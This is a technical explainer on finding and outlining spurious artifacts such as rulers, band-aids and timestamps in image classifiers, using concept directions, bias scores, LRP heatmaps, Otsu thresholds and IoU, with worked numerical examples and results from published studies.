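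*Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) ran the same comparison on ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, after inserting a green box beside cartoon birds and a bright reflection on skin images. The table gives the average cosine similarity with the true direction, where 1 is an exact match.

| Images used to compute the direction | Green box: Pattern-CAV | Green box: classifier | Reflection: Pattern-CAV | Reflection: classifier |
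|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, identical except for the artifact | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary images from the dataset | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

The second row is closer to what most developers have to work with, and even the Pattern-CAV is quite inaccurate there. Part of the error may come from how the "true" difference is measured. For instance, a green box can hide the bird's beak, so the difference for that image also includes the loss of the beak.

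The SVM is therefore better for finding images that contain an artifact. The Pattern-CAV is better for tasks that depend on the direction itself, such as removing the artifact's influence from a network or adding the direction to an image's activations to see whether the network's answer changes.

### Finding the images that annotators missed

An annotator who starts from a cluster of ruler images doesn't have to look through the whole of ISIC2019 for the rest. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* describes a loop:

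1. Label the images from the cluster as artifact images and treat all the others as clean.
2. Fit an artifact direction to these labels.
3. Compute the bias score of every image that currently counts as clean.
4. Inspect a fixed number of the highest-scoring images and correct the labels of those that do contain the artifact.
5. Fit the direction again, and repeat until the labels stop changing.

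Some labels are wrong in the first round, because every image with an undiscovered ruler counts as clean. This does limited harm to the Pattern-CAV. Suppose a tenth of the supposedly clean images contain rulers and otherwise resemble the labelled ruler images. The difference between the two averages then shrinks by a tenth but still points the same way. The mislabelled images do affect where an SVM places its boundary, because each one adds to the loss in proportion to how far it lies on the wrong side. *Navigating Neural Space* found Pattern-CAVs more robust to labelling errors and to having few labelled images.

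Pahde and colleagues used bias scores to find unlabelled rulers and pacemakers. They also found a mole photograph with barely visible ink that the annotators had not marked. In the controlled datasets, unaltered images that scored high for the black circle or the timestamp contained natural artifacts resembling the inserted ones. These are individual examples, so they don't indicate how many labels the loop would correct in a whole dataset.

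The loop can also miss variants of an artifact, because the annotator sees only high-scoring images. If the first cluster contains only white rulers, an image with a transparent ruler may never score high enough for the annotator to see it.

### How well the scores rank images

To measure this ranking, Pahde and colleagues fitted SVM directions for six artifacts and scored test images not used in the fitting. They report two numbers, one of which is AUROC. This is the AUC from the band-aid comparison, except that each pair now has one image with the artifact and one without it. In the hair-and-ruler example, the direction (1, 0) orders three of the four possible pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75.

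To compute average precision, we go down the ranking from the top. At each artifact image, we calculate what share of the images so far contain the artifact, and then we average these shares. The direction (1, 0) ranks a ruler image first (1 out of 1), the hairy image second, and the other ruler image third (2 out of 3), so its average precision is 0.83.

AUROC and average precision can differ widely when the artifact is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 images contain a pacemaker and 20 clean images score higher than all 10. The AUROC is still 0.98, because the other 970 clean images score lower than every pacemaker image. The average precision is only 0.21, which better reflects what an annotator would see when opening the images from the highest score down, with 20 clean images before the first pacemaker.

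The table covers two of the artifacts in VGG16. Each cell gives AUROC, then average precision. The neuron columns use one neuron's activation as the score. The researchers used a separate set of labelled images to pick the best neuron in each layer.

| Convolutional layer | Pacemaker, direction | Pacemaker, neuron | Timestamp, direction | Timestamp, neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4th | 0.70, 0.16 | 0.64, 0.08 | 0.97, 0.85 | 0.84, 0.29 |
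| 7th | 0.91, 0.62 | 0.73, 0.25 | 0.93, 0.63 | 0.89, 0.63 |
| 10th | 0.98, 0.87 | 0.91, 0.52 | 0.98, 0.74 | 0.94, 0.52 |
| 13th | 0.96, 0.82 | 0.79, 0.41 | 0.98, 0.43 | 0.97, 0.83 |

The pacemaker direction is nearly useless to an annotator at the fourth layer but very good at the tenth. This may be because low layers respond mostly to edges and simple textures, which a chest X-ray has everywhere. The timestamp is already easy to retrieve at the fourth layer. Retrieval of band-aids hardly depends on the layer, with an average precision of at least 0.98 in every layer tested in VGG16 and ResNet50.

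A direction usually detects an artifact better than the best single neuron does. The researchers tested six artifacts at nine layers in VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer (a newer network design), and the direction had the higher average precision in 50 of the 54 combinations. The gap is largest for raised brightness. At the fourth layer of VGG16, the direction has an average precision of 0.97, compared with 0.04 for the best neuron. The brightness signal there must be spread over many neurons, which fits with the earlier failure to find a brightness neuron by eye.

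There was one tie, and the neuron won the other three. In the last block of ResNet50, a single neuron retrieves pacemakers with an average precision of 0.95, against 0.77 for the direction. For timestamps at the 13th layer of VGG16 it is 0.83 against 0.43, although the direction's AUROC is slightly higher. (The third win, for the black circle, is only 0.88 against 0.86.)

A single neuron is also a direction, with a weight of 1 for that neuron and 0 for all the others, so the SVM could have chosen it. The fault is therefore in how the SVM fitted the direction, not in using a direction. Perhaps the SVM gave weight to neurons that helped on the training images but added noise on the test images. Testing every neuron requires no labels beyond those needed to fit the direction, so it seems worth doing both.

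### When there is no clean direction to find

Representing an artifact as a direction assumes that the artifact is linearly separable in some layer, meaning that a flat boundary can divide the activations of images with the artifact from the rest. Such a layer may not exist. For example, if an annotator uses one label for both overexposed and underexposed X-rays, the two groups may lie on opposite sides of the normal images, in which case no single direction will give both a high score. Pahde and colleagues mention a method that draws curved boundaries, but a curved boundary has no single perpendicular to use as the artifact direction.

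Developers try several layers and keep the one that works best on labelled images. *GCAV* (2025) reports that directions computed separately at different layers are often inconsistent, so a result at one layer may not hold at another. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) found that the direction also changes with the random sample of clean images used for comparison, and becomes steadier as the sample grows.

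A harder problem is entanglement, where the artifact's direction overlaps with the direction of something else. One cause is correlation in the dataset. Suppose hair appears in three quarters of the ruler images but only a quarter of the others. The Pattern-CAV in the two-neuron example then changes from (2, 0) to (3.5, 1.5), because it also picks up the difference in hair between the two groups. The SVM direction is still (1, −1), because some images contain only a ruler or only hair, which allows the two to be separated. The Pattern-CAV is therefore robust to distractors only when they are about equally common in both groups.

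Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, created this situation on purpose. They added a timestamp to 40 percent of the photographs of blond celebrities and 0.5 percent of the photographs of other celebrities. They then added a white box to half of the images with a timestamp and a tenth of those without. A heatmap for the timestamp's Pattern-CAV also highlighted the box. When they removed that direction from the network's activations, accuracy on images with neither artifact dropped significantly.

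Real artifacts can overlap with evidence that the classifier needs. Bareeva and colleagues computed bias scores for the reflection artifact on clean skin images and found the highest scores on images with pale skin or white patches, features that may matter for the diagnosis. When they removed the directions for reflections, band-aids and skin markers from a ResNet18 network, its accuracy on images without these artifacts fell from 83.3 to 61.0 percent. This drop suggests that the directions also carried information the network needed for classification.

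The same feature may also be an artifact for one class and evidence for another. In an example from Bareeva and colleagues, the striped hurdles in horse photographs share a direction with zebra stripes. For such cases, Pahde and colleagues suggest computing the bias score from a neuron's relevance to one class rather than its activation, so that stripes can count as suspicious for "horse" and legitimate for "zebra".

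Erogullari and colleagues try to separate entangled directions after the fact. They fit the directions for many concepts together and add a penalty for overlap:

$$L = L_{\text{CAV}} + \alpha \, \lVert C C^{\top} - I \rVert^2 .$$

$L_{\text{CAV}}$ is the ordinary Pattern-CAV objective, and $C$ is a matrix with one direction per row. If the rows have length 1, $CC^{\top}$ contains the cosine similarity of every pair of directions. The identity matrix $I$ has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the penalty is zero only when all the directions are at right angles to each other.

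If the penalty weight $\alpha$ is too high, the directions become perpendicular but stop corresponding to their concepts, and AUROC drops sharply. In one experiment, values between 0.0001 and 1 made the directions almost perfectly perpendicular and gave a slightly higher average AUROC than no penalty. The penalty doesn't improve every direction; in another run, the one for "pale skin" improved the most and the one for "young" got worse. In the timestamp experiment, the new direction highlighted the timestamp without the box, and removing that direction left accuracy high on images with and without timestamps.

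Making the artifact's direction perpendicular to those of other concepts requires labels for those concepts as well as for the artifact. The celebrity photographs come with 40 labelled attributes, and the researchers knew where they had put the boxes, but few skin-image datasets have labels for pale skin or white patches. The true directions also may not be perpendicular. In the two-neuron example, a ruler changes the activations by (2, 0) and hair by (3, 3), so the true directions are 45 degrees apart. Forcing them to 90 degrees would make at least one of them wrong.

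## Turning a heatmap into an artifact mask

A high bias score suggests that an image contains a ruler, but doesn't show which pixels the ruler covers. To cut the ruler out, a developer needs an artifact mask, a map of the pixels that belong to the artifact. A binary mask marks each pixel as part of the artifact or not, while a soft mask marks the degree to which each pixel belongs to it.

Pahde and colleagues introduced a way to compute such masks in *Reveal to Revise* and built on it in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*. The network's layers compute the bias score from the pixels, just as they compute a class score. LRP can therefore divide the bias score among the pixels, as it does with a class score.

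### From the bias score to the pixels

The method has four steps:

1. Run an image that contains the artifact through the network, up to the layer of the artifact direction $\mathbf{h}$, and record the activations $\mathbf{a}(x)$.
2. Multiply the activations by the direction, entry by entry, to get $\mathbf{R} = \mathbf{a}(x) \circ \mathbf{h}$.
3. Treat $\mathbf{R}$ as the relevance of the neurons in that layer and pass it down to the pixels with LRP.
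4. Use the resulting heatmap as a soft mask, or apply a threshold to get a binary one.

Each entry of $\mathbf{R}$ is one neuron's contribution $h_i \, a_i(x)$ to the bias score, so the entries add up to the score. The result is the same as adding an output unit with weights $\mathbf{h}$ to the network and starting LRP from that unit.

The two-pixel network from the explanation of LRP shows how this differs from an ordinary heatmap. Pixel P lies on a band-aid and pixel M on a mole. Unit A's activation is 2, with 1.5 from P and 0.5 from M. Unit B's activation is 1, with 0.25 from P and 0.75 from M. Suppose the artifact direction for band-aids is (3, −2).

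| | "Benign" score | Bias score |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on A and B | 3 and 2 | 3 and −2 |
| Relevance of A and B | 6 and 2 | 6 and −2 |
| Relevance of the band-aid pixel | 4.5 + 0.5 = 5 | 4.5 − 0.5 = 4 |
| Relevance of the mole pixel | 1.5 + 1.5 = 3 | 1.5 − 1.5 = 0 |
| Total | 8 | 4 |

The mole activates both units, but its effects on the bias score cancel, so all the relevance ends up on the band-aid. In a real network the cancellation is rarely this exact, and some relevance stays on other parts of the image.

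A linear classifier finds a direction like (3, −2), which cancels the distractor. A Pattern-CAV would follow the band-aid's own effect on the two units, (1.5, 0.25), and would leave 29 percent of the relevance on the mole pixel. It is still unclear which kind of direction gives better masks in practice, because a linear classifier trained on a real layer may also give weight to neurons that have little to do with band-aids, and their relevance then ends up on unrelated pixels.

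A direction fitted to maximum activations has one weight per neuron, but in most image networks a neuron has an activation at every position. A simple solution is to apply each neuron's weight at all positions. The heatmap can then show all the markings along a ruler, not just the one that activates the neuron most.

The sign of $\mathbf{h}$ is easy to get wrong. *Reveal to Revise* describes $\mathbf{h}$ as pointing from images with the artifact towards images without it, the reverse of the convention used here. Reversing $\mathbf{h}$ changes the sign of every score in the heatmap, so a threshold would select the wrong pixels.

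The developer also has to choose a layer. In a VGG-16 network, Pahde and colleagues used the 4th convolutional layer for band-aids, the 6th for skin markers, and the 13th and last for rulers and the "L" marker. This order is plausible because a low layer can detect a patch of uniform colour, while the arrangement of lines in a ruler or letter may take more layers to recognise. The best layer for outlining an artifact may not be the best for finding images that contain it.

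### Why a heatmap of the diagnosis makes a poor mask

If a developer thresholds an existing heatmap of the diagnosis, the resulting mask could include part of the mole. In the two-pixel network, three eighths of the relevance for "benign" lies on the mole. Pasting such a cut-out onto another image would transfer some evidence for the diagnosis along with the band-aid, and if the classifier's answer changed, nobody could tell which of the two had caused it.

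The heatmap for a class combines everything the network used. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a photograph of a woodpecker, the northern flicker. The ordinary heatmap mainly highlights the bird's head. Separate heatmaps for individual neurons showed that some responded to a red spot and to black eyes on the head, and others to dots on the torso. The dots were the most relevant feature for the classification, which someone looking at the ordinary heatmap would probably not have guessed.

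A heatmap of the diagnosis is even less useful when the classifier doesn't use the artifact. The neural network that Lapuschkin and colleagues trained on horse photographs made almost no use of the watermark, so a heatmap of its "horse" score can't outline the watermark. A heatmap of a bias score can, as long as some layer of the network responds to watermarks. Without bias-score heatmaps, researchers could make masks only for artifacts that the classifier already appears to use, and they could never show that a classifier is unaffected by an artifact.

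For the same reason, a bright band-aid in the heatmap of a bias score is not evidence of a shortcut. The heatmap is calculated from only the chosen layer and the layers below it, so it would be exactly the same even if the layers above ignored band-aids completely. It explains only the artifact detector, and the transplant test is needed to check whether the classifier uses what the detector finds.

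CRP, the method behind the woodpecker heatmaps, can also isolate a band-aid neuron. But it starts from the class score, so the heatmap is faint if that neuron contributes little to the diagnosis. This makes CRP less reliable for outlining an artifact that the classifier may not use.

Pahde and colleagues point out that developers can also use a dataset's masks to test other networks. The masks still depend on how the first network detected the artifact, so they omit any part it missed.

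### Choosing a threshold

To turn the heatmap into a binary mask, the developer needs a threshold above which a pixel counts as part of the artifact. A fixed threshold won't work for every image, because the scores may be ten times higher in one heatmap than in another. Pahde and colleagues use Otsu's method, which chooses a separate threshold for each heatmap.

Otsu's method tries every possible threshold. Each one divides the pixels into a low group and a high group. If the groups contain the shares $w_0$ and $w_1$ of all the pixels and have average values $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$, the variance between the groups is

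$$\sigma_B^2 = w_0 \, w_1 \, (\mu_0 - \mu_1)^2 ,$$

and the method keeps the threshold with the highest result. The last factor favours groups with very different averages. The product $w_0 w_1$ is largest when the groups are equal in size, which discourages the method from splitting off a single extreme pixel.

Take a heatmap with only eight pixels, whose values are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 8 and 9.

| Threshold between | Average of low group | Average of high group | $w_0 w_1$ | Variance between groups |
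|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 3.67 | 0.188 | 2.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.60 | 6.33 | 0.234 | 7.7 |
| 2 and 8 | 0.83 | 8.50 | 0.188 | 11.0 |
| 8 and 9 | 1.86 | 9.00 | 0.109 | 5.6 |

The best threshold lies between 2 and 8, so the mask contains the last two pixels. The total variance of the eight values is 11.4, of which only 0.4 is within the groups. The total doesn't depend on the threshold, so maximising the variance between the groups is the same as minimising the variance within them.

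Otsu's method assumes that there are two groups. Suppose a heatmap has the values 0, 0, 0, 0, 3, 3, 9 and 9, where the 9s are the edge of a band-aid and the 3s are its middle. A threshold between 0 and 3 would capture the whole band-aid and scores 9. A threshold between 3 and 9 scores 12, so Otsu's method keeps only the edge.

The method also returns a mask for practically any heatmap, including a meaningless one. If we divide the eight values in the table by 1,000, the variances shrink but the best threshold still separates the same two pixels. A faint heatmap from a clean image therefore yields a mask, just as a strong heatmap from an image with a band-aid does. Evenly spread values do too. Given the integers 0 to 7, the method splits the list in half, although the gap between 3 and 4 is no larger than any other.

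The share of the variance that lies between the groups gives a partial warning. It is 96 percent for the heatmap in the table and 76 percent for the evenly spread values. But it doesn't change when all the values shrink by the same factor, so it can't flag a faint heatmap with a few slightly brighter pixels.

It is safer to decide beforehand which images should get a mask. The procedure in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* computes masks only for images with an artifact label, after people have inspected the images with high bias scores. The paper also has no masks for raised brightness, because it has no outline. A developer could also check the masks by fitting a direction to randomly shuffled labels and making masks from that. If these look much like the real masks, the real ones probably reflect general features of the images, such as strong edges, more than the artifact.

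Some uses don't need a threshold. Pahde and colleagues retrained networks to ignore the black circle and the timestamp, using either soft or binary masks. On test images with the artifact inserted, the two versions differed in accuracy by at most three percentage points. A soft mask can also paste an artifact by blending the two images in proportion to the mask's values, but a band-aid pasted this way is half-transparent wherever the heatmap is dim.

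### Masks for vision transformers

Pahde and colleagues consider LRP and similar methods unreliable for vision transformers, so they measure each region's effect on the bias score directly. They use the SLIC algorithm to divide the image into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. Then they estimate each superpixel's contribution to the bias score with SHAP, a method based on the Shapley value from game theory.

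A superpixel's Shapley value is the average amount by which uncovering it raises the score, over all possible orders of uncovering the superpixels. Suppose an image has only two superpixels, a band-aid and a mole. The bias score is 0 with both hidden, 6 with only the band-aid visible, 1 with only the mole visible, and 8 with both visible. Uncovering the band-aid first adds 6, and uncovering it second adds 7, so its value is 6.5. Uncovering the mole first adds 1, and uncovering it second adds 2, so its value is 1.5. The two values sum to 8, the score of the full image.

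In general, if $N$ is the set of all $n$ superpixels and $s(S)$ is the bias score when only the superpixels in $S$ are visible, the value of superpixel $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|! \, (n - |S| - 1)!}{n!} \bigl( s(S \cup \{j\}) - s(S) \bigr) .$$

With 50 superpixels there are about $10^{15}$ combinations, so software tests a sample and estimates the values. It still has to run the network many times for each image, while LRP needs only one forward and one backward pass. The software also has to replace the hidden superpixels with something, such as uniform grey patches, and those patches may affect the network's output.

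Every pixel in a superpixel gets the same value, so any threshold either keeps the whole superpixel or drops it. If a superpixel has 100 pixels and the letters of a timestamp cover 40 of them, the mask either includes 60 pixels of background or loses 40 pixels of text. SLIC draws the superpixel boundaries from the colours in the image, before the network is involved. Large patches of one colour, such as band-aids, should be masked most accurately, since superpixel boundaries tend to follow their edges. Thin ruler markings are more likely to share a superpixel with the skin around them.

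### Colour rules and hand annotation

The most direct way to get masks is to have people draw them. A careful annotator can outline a whole band-aid, including any part that the network ignores. But every image needs its own outline, and Rieger and colleagues note that collecting such annotations can be very expensive. Annotators can also easily miss some artifacts, such as barely visible ink.

Rieger and colleagues used a colour rule to avoid drawing masks for thousands of band-aids by hand. They divided each skin image into segments with SLIC, and the band-aids usually formed their own segments because their colour differed from the rest of the picture. The researchers then selected the segments whose average colour differed substantially from what they call "typical caucasian skin tone". They described colours both as amounts of red, green and blue and as hue, saturation and brightness,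 because a band-aid might stand out in only one of these. In one of their examples, the band-aid was much more saturated than the rest of the image.

This rule needs no neural network or labelled images, but it does require knowing the colours of the artifact and its surroundings. It will tend to miss a beige band-aid on light skin. It could also select a dark mole, or healthy skin on a darker-skinned patient, because both differ from the reference colour, so the thresholds need careful tuning. A developer would have to write separate rules for rulers, timestamps and pacemakers.

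Errors in the masks might affect what a network learns from them. After training a network to ignore the masked regions, Rieger and colleagues had the impression that it paid less attention to band-aids that differed greatly in colour from light skin. They suggest that the network may find these band-aids easier to identify. Another possible reason is that the colour rule finds them more reliably, so training more consistently discouraged the network from using vivid band-aids than beige ones.

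### Activation maps of single neurons

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, made masks for a large collection of everyday photographs without specifying any artifacts in advance. They used a ResNet-50 network trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to its input, because earlier work had found that the neurons of such networks often correspond to things people can recognise. They proceeded as follows:

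1. For each of 232 classes, they selected the five neurons in the second-to-last layer that contributed most to the class on average. This gave 1,160 pairs of a class and a neuron.
2. For each pair, they showed crowd workers the five images that activated the neuron most, with heatmaps. Five workers judged whether the neuron responded to part of the main object, to a separate object, or to the background. If most chose one of the last two, the neuron counted as spurious.
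3. They took the 65 training images of the class that activated the neuron most, and made a soft mask for each.

The workers classified 160 of the 1,160 pairs as spurious. To make a mask, the researchers rescaled the neuron's activations at all positions to run from 0 to 1, then enlarged them to the size of the image. If several spurious neurons applied to the same image, the researchers gave each pixel its highest value across their masks.

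This takes little labour because a judgement about five images provides masks for 65. To check that the judgement held across all 65, the researchers showed workers the five images with the highest activations and the five with the lowest. For 152 of the 160 spurious pairs (95 percent), most workers said that both sets of heatmaps focused on the same thing. This is good evidence that the masks mark a consistent feature, but the workers didn't judge how well the masks' outlines fit it.

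The outlines can be rough. For an image 224 pixels wide, the last maps in a ResNet-50 have only 7 × 7 positions, so each position corresponds to a square of 32 × 32 pixels. Singla and Feizi acknowledge that a mask may not cover the whole feature. It may also cover too much. One neuron's heatmap included both a cougar and the wires in front of it. When the researchers altered the image to increase the neuron's activation, the wires became more prominent, which showed that the neuron was responding to the wires, but the mask still included the cougar.

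Their experiments could tolerate such errors because they only added noise to each pixel, in proportion to its mask value, and measured how far the classifier's accuracy fell. A cougar with a little noise on it is still recognisable. But a transplant with the same mask would copy part of the cougar into the new image.

People also need a clear definition of what counts as spurious. Singla and Feizi first defined a spurious feature as one that could be removed without changing the label. Workers then marked a dog's limbs as spurious, since a dog without visible limbs is still recognisable as one. In the final version, Singla and Feizi asked workers whether the feature was part of the object.

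A single neuron is also a direction, so developers can use LRP to compute a finer heatmap for it. They would still need that neuron to respond to the whole artifact and little else.

### Segmentation models

A segmentation model is a network trained to outline objects. Some recent ones accept a prompt, so a developer can use them on a new kind of object without further training. The first models in Meta's Segment Anything series outline an object that the user clicks on or encloses in a box. Segment Anything 3, from 2025, also accepts a short phrase such as "ruler" and outlines every match in the image. MedSAM, one of several adaptations for medicine, takes a box as its prompt and was trained on over a million medical images with masks. Those masks mostly cover anatomy and disease, so it may be less accurate for band-aids and timestamps.

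With a phrase as the prompt, a developer could produce masks for a whole dataset with almost no manual work. But someone must first know about the artifact and be able to name it. Developers would have struggled to request the blue padding around the aeroplane photographs before SpRAy revealed it, and a phrase such as "faint ink" may not produce a usable mask.

A heatmap and a segmentation model can outline different regions even when both work as intended, because the heatmap shows what the network responds to and the segmentation model outlines whatever a person names. When Pahde and colleagues computed masks for the inserted black circle, they found that the networks responded only to its border, so the masks left out most of the circle. A segmentation model prompted for the black region would ideally return all of it.

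| Source of the mask | Labour | What the developer must know | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap from an artifact direction | Labels for a set of images | Which images contain the artifact | Covers only the part that the network responds to |
| Hand annotation | An outline for each image | What the artifact looks like | Overlooked artifacts, imprecise edges |
| Colour rule | Writing and tuning the rule | The colours of the artifact and its surroundings | Misses artifacts of similar colour, includes other unusual colours |
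| Activation map of a neuron | A judgement on a few images per neuron | Nothing about the artifact in advance | Coarse outline, may include neighbouring objects |
| Prompted segmentation | One phrase, or a click or box per image | The artifact's name or location | Misses artifacts that are hard to name |

It is usually better to transplant the whole object, because images from a clinic will show whole band-aids, not just their edges. The heatmap is more useful when nobody can say exactly what the artifact is, or when a developer wants to know which part of it the network detects. It may be possible to combine the two methods by using the heatmap's brightest point as the click for a segmentation model, which would then outline the artifact. If that point fell on the mole, the model would outline the mole instead, so someone would still have to inspect the masks.

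## How accurate the masks are

Anyone looking through a set of masks can spot one that outlines a mole instead of a ruler, but choosing between two layers or two methods requires measuring their masks against the artifact's true outline. Researchers know this outline for artifacts they inserted themselves, so nearly all published accuracy figures come from these controlled artifacts.

### Two measures

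In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde and colleagues use two measures. The first is the share of the heatmap's total score that lies inside the true region. (The same share, computed on a heatmap of the diagnosis, serves later as a measure of reliance on the artifact. Here the heatmap explains the bias score.) The second is intersection over union (IoU), also called the Jaccard index, which compares the binary mask $M$ with the true region $G$:

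$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap G|}{|M \cup G|} .$$

Intersection over union divides the number of pixels in both the mask and the artifact by the number of pixels in either. A perfect mask scores 1, and a mask that misses the artifact completely scores 0.

A heatmap can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose an image has 100 pixels and the artifact covers 10 of them. If two artifact pixels score 5 and every other pixel scores 0, the share is 100 percent, but the mask contains only two of the ten artifact pixels, so the IoU is 0.2. If instead all ten artifact pixels score 5 and the other 90 pixels score 1, the share is 50 out of 140, or 36 percent, but Otsu's method picks out exactly the ten artifact pixels, so the IoU is 1.

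The share also depends on the artifact's size, because a heatmap with the same score everywhere puts 40 percent of its total on an artifact that covers 40 percent of the image. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Asare, Sagoe and Kissi, 2026) accounts for size by comparing heatmaps with chance. On 500 endoscopy images with expert outlines of polyps, the heatmaps of two networks focused on the polyp at 3.6 times the chance level.

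The same small error in a mask's outline lowers IoU more for thin objects than for large ones. If the strokes of a letter are 3 pixels wide and the mask is one pixel too wide on each side, the IoU is about 0.6. The same error around a band-aid 60 pixels square gives 0.94. Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, report an IoU of 0.65 for ChimeraNet, a network built specifically to outline hair and ruler markings. It labels 98.23 percent of pixels correctly, but that is easy to achieve because most pixels are background.

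### Results for the timestamp and the black circle

Pahde and colleagues measured masks for the inserted timestamp and the inserted black circle. Each cell gives the share, then the IoU.

| Network and layer | Timestamp | Black circle |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, 4th convolutional layer | 0.18, 0.26 | 0.50, 0.14 |
| VGG16, 7th | 0.38, 0.58 | 0.45, 0.11 |
| VGG16, 10th | 0.53, 0.60 | 0.45, 0.11 |
| VGG16, 13th | 0.44, 0.52 | 0.32, 0.08 |
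| ResNet50, block 1 | 0.28, 0.42 | 0.55, 0.16 |
| ResNet50, block 2 | 0.63, 0.68 | 0.49, 0.12 |
| ResNet50, block 3 | 0.74, 0.65 | 0.48, 0.09 |
| ResNet50, block 4 | 0.69, 0.58 | 0.40, 0.04 |

The best timestamp mask has an IoU of 0.68. If a mask with that score is the same size as the timestamp, it covers about 81 percent of the timestamp, and about 19 percent of the mask is background. That is decent for thin text and slightly better than ChimeraNet's result on hair, though the two tasks aren't really comparable.

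Mask accuracy depends heavily on the layer. In VGG16, the fourth layer was the best of the four at ranking timestamp images above clean ones, but it produces by far the worst timestamp masks. A developer working with a real artifact has no true masks to compare against, so can't choose the layer by measuring mask accuracy. The developer could instead insert a similar artifact, find the layer that outlines it best, and hope that the same layer works for the real one.

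Some of the background in these masks may come from the artifact direction. *Probing the Probes* (2025) generated images to match directions learned from image labels and directions learned from outlined objects. The images for the label-based directions contained more background, such as more water around boats and more road around cars. A "timestamp" label doesn't mark where the timestamp is, so the direction can pick up whatever tends to surround it. Learning from outlines would help, but a developer who had the outlines wouldn't need the heatmap.

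### A mask that follows only the edge

The IoU for the black circle never exceeds 0.16, because the networks respond only to the circle's border.

Suppose an image is 224 pixels wide and 224 pixels high, and black everywhere outside a circle of radius 100. The circle covers about 31,416 of the 50,176 pixels, which leaves 18,760 black ones. A ring 5 pixels wide, just outside the circle's edge, contains $\pi(105^2 - 100^2) \approx 3{,}220$ pixels. All of them are black, so the share of the ring that is black is 100 percent, but the IoU between the ring and the whole black region is only 3,220 / 18,760, or 0.17.

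The measured shares are closer to 50 percent, possibly because the heatmap covers both sides of the edge. The table assumes the heatmap is uniform inside the mask and zero outside it.

| Mask | Share | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| 5-pixel ring just outside the edge | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| 5-pixel ring centred on the edge | 0.51 | 0.08 |
| 10-pixel ring centred on the edge | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| The whole image | 0.37 | 0.37 |
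| 10-pixel ring plus everything outside it | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The 10-pixel ring nearly matches the results for the fourth layer of VGG16 (0.50 and 0.14) and the first block of ResNet50 (0.55 and 0.16). This is only a plausible reading, because the radius is an assumption and other heatmaps could give the same numbers. A mask of the whole image would be useless, yet it would have more than twice the IoU of any mask the researchers measured. The last row suggests an easy repair. Once someone has seen that the mask is a ring, filling in everything outside it raises the IoU to 0.86.

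The ring is inaccurate as an outline of the black region, but it may correctly show what the network detects. Units in low layers tend to respond to edges, and a uniformly black area has none.

I would be wary of concluding that the black area has no effect, though.

LRP gives no relevance to a unit whose activation is zero, even if the network distinguishes black from skin by that lack of activation. A direct check would be to paste only a thin black ring onto clean images. If the bias score rose as much as it does for the whole black region, the ring would accurately show what the detector uses.

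The artifact direction may also respond most strongly to the edge of the inserted circle. Wegley and colleagues found natural vignetting, meaning dark corners or a dark circular frame, in 9,187 of the 25,331 images in ISIC2019. A direction that separates images with inserted circles from all other images must also separate them from these naturally vignetted ones, perhaps by the sharpness of the edge.

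IoU compares a mask only with a human outline, so it can't show what the network uses. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) makes this point about disease heatmaps. The experimenters covered each cell of a 16 × 16 grid in turn, ranked the cells by how much the class score changed, and compared that ranking with the heatmap's. For one common type of heatmap, the rank correlation (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation) was 0.20 in one network and 0.14 in another. A heatmap can therefore overlap well with a radiologist's box and still be a poor guide to which regions affect the network's output.

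### Training a network to ignore the masked region

Another way to judge a mask is to use it. Right for the Right Reasons (RRR), a method that Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez introduced in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017), trains a network to be insensitive to the pixels inside a mask. It adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda \sum_p \left( m_p \, \frac{\partial \log f(x)}{\partial x_p} \right)^2 .$$

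Here $m_p$ is 1 if pixel $p$ lies inside the mask and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much the network's output $f(x)$ changes when that pixel changes slightly, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a classifier has two input pixels, P on a band-aid and M on a mole, and its score for "benign" is 2P + M. When both pixels equal 1, the score is 3. The rule 3M gives the same score, so the ordinary loss is the same for both rules. If the mask covers P, and we simplify the arithmetic by applying the penalty to the score itself, the penalty is $4\lambda$ for the first rule and zero for the second. Training therefore moves the classifier towards relying on the mole.

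An incomplete mask can let the network avoid the penalty by using the part of the artifact that the mask misses. If the band-aid had a second pixel outside the mask, for example, the network could switch to that pixel. The ring-shaped mask around the black circle should be an extreme case, since it leaves out most of the artifact.

Pahde and colleagues retrained networks with automatic masks and with true ones. The table gives accuracy on test images with the artifact inserted, using binary automatic masks.

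| Network and artifact | Highest IoU in any layer | No correction | Automatic masks | True masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, black circle | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| VGG16, timestamp | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ResNet50, black circle | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| ResNet50, timestamp | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

In VGG16, the poor masks of the circle worked as well as perfect ones, probably because the network was sensitive to the circle's edge, which the masks did cover. Extending the penalty to the black interior would add little if the derivatives there were already close to zero. Masking extra pixels also does limited harm, because the penalty applies only to images that contain the artifact, and the network can still learn from the same positions in all the others.

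In ResNet50, automatic masks achieved 65 percent of the gain from true masks for the circle and 70 percent for the timestamp. These figures are similar even though the IoUs are far apart, so IoU is a poor predictor of how useful a mask is for RRR. With only four comparisons and no repeated runs reported, small differences are weak evidence.

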